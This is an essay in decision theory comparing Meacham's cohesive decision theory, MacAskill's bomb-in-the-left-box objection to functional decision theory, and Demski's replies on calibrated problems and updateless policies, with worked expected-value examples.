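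A CDT agent ignores the predictions and backs the Yankees, for an average gain of $7 over the series. An EDT agent always backs the Red Sox, and loses $7 on average. If she hears that she will win, she prefers the Red Sox because a winning bet on them pays more, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers them because a losing bet costs less. Had she been able to bind herself before hearing the predictions, she would have backed the Yankees, so by the Binding Principle her losses do not count against EDT. The principle helps CDT less in Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent who can bind herself will still take both boxes if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born.

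But it does excuse CDT in other cases. A man in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo believes that Death is probably waiting in whichever city he will go to. Each time he makes progress towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back towards the other. He is an hour from either city and has five hours before nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. A CDT agent will wander for four of those hours, tired and thirsty, whereas if he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go straight there.

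Meacham rejects the principle that a decision theory's bad results can be excused because an agent able to bind herself would avoid them. An agent with that extra option faces a different problem, and doing well there doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. Omniscient agents would avoid the bad results too, but nobody ignores those results for that reason. Some rules avoid disaster without binding, including one that tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do, and the excuse would be fair only if there were no such rules.

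### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham calls this rule cohesive decision theory. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's current credences, her utilities and her options. A strategy is thus a kind of policy, and its value is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here ic stands for the agent's initial credences and iu for her initial utilities, and the sum runs over the possible worlds w. The colon can stand for either causal or evidential dependence on the strategy. The agent finds the best strategy and performs the act it assigns to the problem she now faces. The strategy takes her current credences as an input, so she still responds to what she learns.

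Unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's theories, cohesive decision theory applies to an agent who has made no plan and has no special willpower. Their theories would require Eve to stop taking pieces if she had earlier committed herself to stopping. Cohesive decision theory permits her to stop whether or not she ever thought about it.

In a second version, the agent uses her current utilities and her best guess about what her initial credences were:

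CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

For example, suppose that an agent facing Omega after tails does not remember when its engineer built it. It is 80% sure that it existed before the toss and initially gave heads a probability of one half. Otherwise, its engineer built it after the toss, with the result in its memory. The policy of paying is worth 0.8 × $4,950 − 0.2 × $100 = $3,940, so the agent pays. A third version also coordinates different agents. It assigns a strategy to every possible agent, ranks these assignments by an objective ur-prior, and has each agent play its part in the best one.

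One objection to Meacham's cohesive decision theory is that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. Meacham replies that this assumes what it is meant to prove if "reasonable" means whatever ordinary decision theory prescribes. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, he says, an agent who follows the theory is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences. He thinks the theory should be judged only by whether it gives the right answers in particular cases. He also finds it arbitrary to use the agent's actual initial credences, and prefers an ur-prior or the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

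By that test, the theory has weaknesses, two of which Meacham admits in a footnote. Its evidential version leads to one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent. It also gives bad advice to an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. Suppose she values an evening at the bar without drinking at 10, an evening at home at 5, and an evening of drinking at −50. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to the theory she should go. But if she is 90% sure that she will drink, the expected value of going is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −44. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home, which is better for someone who cannot rely on her later self. Cohesive decision theory suits an agent that will follow the best strategy at every step, as a well-built program might.

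### A bomb in the left box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which following the best policy is fatal. The last man in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him slowly to death if he takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated him to predict his choice. She put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that he would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in either box. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote in a note that she had predicted he would take the right box. He is happy with his life and knows that nobody will ever predict him again.

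Let V be the value in dollars that he puts on his life. Judged from before the prediction, the two policies for what to do on seeing a bomb have these expected costs:

- take the right box: just under $100
- take the left box: V × 10⁻²⁴

Taking the left box is the better policy if V, the dollar value he places on his life, is below about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. If he values his life at $10 million, the policy costs him a tiny fraction of a cent in expectation. An FDT or UDT agent therefore takes the left box and burns to death, while CDT and EDT agents pay the $100.

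MacAskill objects that the man can see the bomb. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what state the world is in and what each option will give him should choose the option that gives him the most. Expected utility is a method for dealing with uncertainty, and the man faces none. MacAskill thinks the principle constrains any plausible decision theory, and he finds FDT's advice in this case worse than any advice CDT or EDT gives.

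Several commenters replied that the hitchhiker, once safe in the city, also violates the principle by paying. Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs without exception must say that he should keep his money. This is a fair challenge to people who would pay the driver but not take the bomb, though MacAskill can consistently say that both acts are irrational.

Another reply is that the case relies on the horror of the bomb. One commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If she errs 1% of the time, taking the left box costs $10 on average and taking the right box costs $99. Someone who sees the fine and takes the left box anyway pays $1,000 to avoid paying $100, which is odd, but no odder than paying Omega. The horror may explain why so many people feel sure about the bomb, but the disagreement remains in the version with the fine.

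Defenders of FDT also argue that the reasoning for taking one box in Newcomb's problem leads to taking the left box. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an August 2025 post, traces such disputes to subjunctive dependence, which links the prediction to the choice in both cases.

Abram Demski compares the man to a gambler who took a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. Given the probabilities in the problem, someone who would take the left box almost never meets a bomb. But the comparison is imperfect because the gambler has already lost his stake, while the man can still save his life for $100. He is more like a gambler who has lost but not yet paid, and whom nobody can force to pay. Demski could answer that a man who would refuse to pay never really made the bet, since the predictor would have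 foreseen the refusal. The remaining disagreement is over whether the man owes anything on a bet that he would have wanted to make but never did.

MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to use the prior at all. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill says that if this person went by his prior, he should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that even by that prior, the best policy was to eat whichever sandwich he turned out to prefer. This answers the sandwich case but not the bomb case, where following the best policy by the prior requires the man to ignore what he can see.

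### What the simulation saw

The case description leaves open whether the simulated man saw a bomb. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* worked through both possibilities.

If the simulation saw two empty boxes, it took the left-hand one, as anybody would, so the predictor should have left the bomb out. An agent who sees a bomb therefore knows that the predictor made her one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake, and that what he does on seeing it had no influence on her. A UDT agent then takes the right-hand box, just as a CDT agent does.

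If the simulation saw a bomb, a man who sees one cannot tell whether he is the simulation. If he cares only about himself, he may take the right box, reasoning that the left box will kill him if he is real, and that his choice makes no difference to him if he is the simulation, because the simulation will end as soon as he has chosen. A UDT agent cannot reason like this, because its utility function does not single out one copy as "me".

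Another commenter replied that even a selfish man would have wanted to bind himself to the left box before he opened his eyes, so taking the right box only shows that he failed to make a useful commitment. The first commenter agreed that the man would have wanted this, but argued that he can say he never made the commitment and that, given his selfish values, taking the right box is now rational. The first commenter could see no answer to this unless selfish values are somehow mistaken, and the other accepted that taking the right box would be rational for the man.

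This seems correct for someone who has such values. The argument that the man would have bound himself shows what would once have been good for him. It gives him a reason to follow the policy now only if he already cares about its results in cases other than his own, or about being loyal to his earlier self.

### Judging acts and judging procedures

MacAskill suggests a way to keep what is attractive in FDT. One can assess acts, characters, rules and decision procedures separately, and the right one in each category is whichever maximises expected utility. Using CDT throughout, one could say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be if others can tell what she is like. Parfit's view of threats has the same structure. This approach also suggests that updateful and updateless theories are compatible, because updateful theories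 are about acts and updateless ones are about policies.

But the man still has to take one of the boxes. MacAskill would have him choose the best act, which is to pay the $100. If he takes the left box because he has trained himself to follow good policies, MacAskill would call his disposition rational but his act irrational.

Demski rejects this reconciliation in a later essay. If a decision theory gives advice, then a decision problem is just a set of beliefs together with a set of available actions, and nothing about how the agent came to have them matters. Demski would rather assess a decision procedure as an engineer assesses a design, by putting it into a problem and seeing how well it does. For this purpose

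- a decision procedure is a function from beliefs and available actions to an action;
- a decision problem is a function, possibly a random one, from a decision procedure to a world and a utility.

The problem can call the procedure more than once, for example to determine what it would do on seeing a full box. But the problem has no access to the procedure's source code, so no problem can include somebody who punishes agents merely for following FDT. A description of the bomb case that starts when the man sees the bomb is incomplete, because it leaves out how a given procedure gets into that position. Once we add the predictor, a procedure that takes the left box hardly ever ends up there.

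Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when that procedure runs. The smoking lesion is not calibrated for CDT. An agent who knows she follows CDT knows that she will smoke whether or not she has the lesion, so she can no longer believe that the statistics linking smoking to cancer apply to her. Demski argues that nobody should criticise a procedure for its performance in a problem that is not calibrated for it. Any procedure can face the transparent Newcomb problem, however, because Omega works out what the procedure would do and fills the box accordingly.

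The answer depends on which calibration condition we require. Demski's weaker condition lets a predictor consider what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs. A stronger condition requires the agent to know that it might be in such a hypothetical, so when it sees a full box, it believes only that the box appears to be full. The stronger condition favours updateful agents, for the same reason that CDT agents do well when they think they might be simulations. Demski prefers the weaker condition because it covers more problems, and an updateless procedure has the highest average utility in each of them. This isn't decisive for someone who doubts that the agent should care about averages, because the method scores procedures by average utility from the start.

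Demski's example of the transparent problem shows how much it matters what Omega predicts. The agent sees that the large box is empty, and Omega would have filled it for an agent who would leave the small box on seeing the large one empty. A UDT agent therefore leaves the small box's $1,000. A commenter objected that the example is wrong because Omega should ask what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and that an agent who sees it empty should take the $1,000.

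The two descriptions involve different predictors. The commenter's Omega is the one from Drescher's problem, where the agent loses nothing by taking the $1,000 when the large box is empty. In Demski's version, Omega instead predicts what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty. With the usual amounts and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that would leave the $1,000 in that case, but would take both boxes if the large one were full, averages 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. An agent that always takes everything averages $11,000. In a footnote, Demski allows for several variants and thinks that the differences matter little for most theories. But they determine whether a UDT agent that sees an empty box leaves with nothing. Demski's version has the same structure as the bomb case, with money at stake instead of a life, because an agent with the best policy sees an empty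 box only when Omega has made a mistake.

Demski also concedes that, although some updateless procedure does best in each calibrated problem, no single procedure does best in all of them. The problem supplies the agent's present beliefs but not its prior, so the procedure needs its own prior. Suppose an agent knows only that Omega's coin landed tails and has no record of the odds. Paying was the better policy if the probability of heads was one half, but not if it was one in a thousand. A procedure that is given only the agent's present beliefs has to choose the same action in both cases. CDT and EDT agents don't need a prior because they use only their present beliefs. One remedy would be for the problem to supply a prior along with the present beliefs, but somebody would still have to decide what that prior should be.

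Demski's last argument, which does not involve design, starts from the idea that an agent is a large collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as an animal's heart and teeth both help keep it alive. Good advice for one decision should not set it against the others. If so, we cannot assess acts and policies separately, because an agent whose act defeats its own policy is working against itself.

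This argument is persuasive for the hitchhiker, whose promise and payment both serve his survival, but less so for the man with the bomb, because his earlier self also wanted him to live. Demski accepts that an agent can refuse to pay Omega without conflict if it cares only about the real world and treats the coin as settling which world is real. Demski has not fully worked out this idea, but it seems to allow the man to take the right box on the same grounds. If so, the ban on infighting does not by itself require an agent to be updateless.

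### What would release the agent

Once Alice has thrown out her steering wheel, she can't change course, whatever she thinks of later. A sophisticated chooser is bound only by physical constraints and new incentives. She abandons a resolution as soon as she would do better by breaking it, and because she knows this, she seldom makes one.

A resolute chooser may reconsider if circumstances are not what she expected when she made her plan. Gauthier's 1994 test also releases her if carrying out the plan would leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it. Suppose that an agent resolved in advance to follow the best policy in each of three cases. It would then act as follows:

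| | Driver, once in the city | Omega, after tails | Bomb in the left box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | keeps the money | refuses | right |
| Gauthier's 1994 test | pays | refuses | right |
| UDT, with a prior that leaves the outcome open | pays | pays | left |

Under Gauthier's test, the agent must keep its plan to pay the driver, because without that plan it would have died in the desert. It may drop its plan to pay Omega, because without that plan it would be $100 richer after tails. It may also drop its plan to take the left box, because without that plan it would have lost only $100. But a predictor can foresee that the agent would drop these plans, so Omega will give it nothing on heads and the bomb's predictor will plant the bomb. An agent that uses this test can therefore keep a bargain that has already benefited it, but it cannot profit from a gamble that requires it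 to accept a loss if the gamble goes badly.

For Parfit and Levy, the agent doesn't need to be released from its resolution, because the resolution never made the act rational. The only remaining question is whether the agent can stop itself from carrying out the act, which may be hard if it has spent years learning to keep its word.

Under cohesive decision theory and UDT, the agent may depart from the policy only if it finds that the policy was never the best one. Its past self could not release it, because the agent is not keeping a promise to its past self. It might find a mistake in its calculation or, if it is open-minded, think of a possibility that its prior left out. Under Meacham's second version, new information about its own origin can also matter. If the agent that was 80% sure it existed before the toss learns that its engineer built it afterwards, the value of paying falls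 from $3,940 to −$100, and it no longer pays. Seeing tails or the bomb does not release it, because the policy already covers those cases.

A real person who saw the bomb would have another reason to take the right box. As one commenter noted, he is much more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to be seeing one of her mistakes. If he values his life at $10 million, the left box is the better policy only if his prior probability that the predictor plants a bomb regardless of what she foresees was less than 1 in 100,000. Hardly anyone should have been that sure of a stranger, so an updateless agent with a sensible prior would also take the right box. It would take the left box only if it started out almost certain that the predictor was as described, perhaps because its designer built that belief into its prior.
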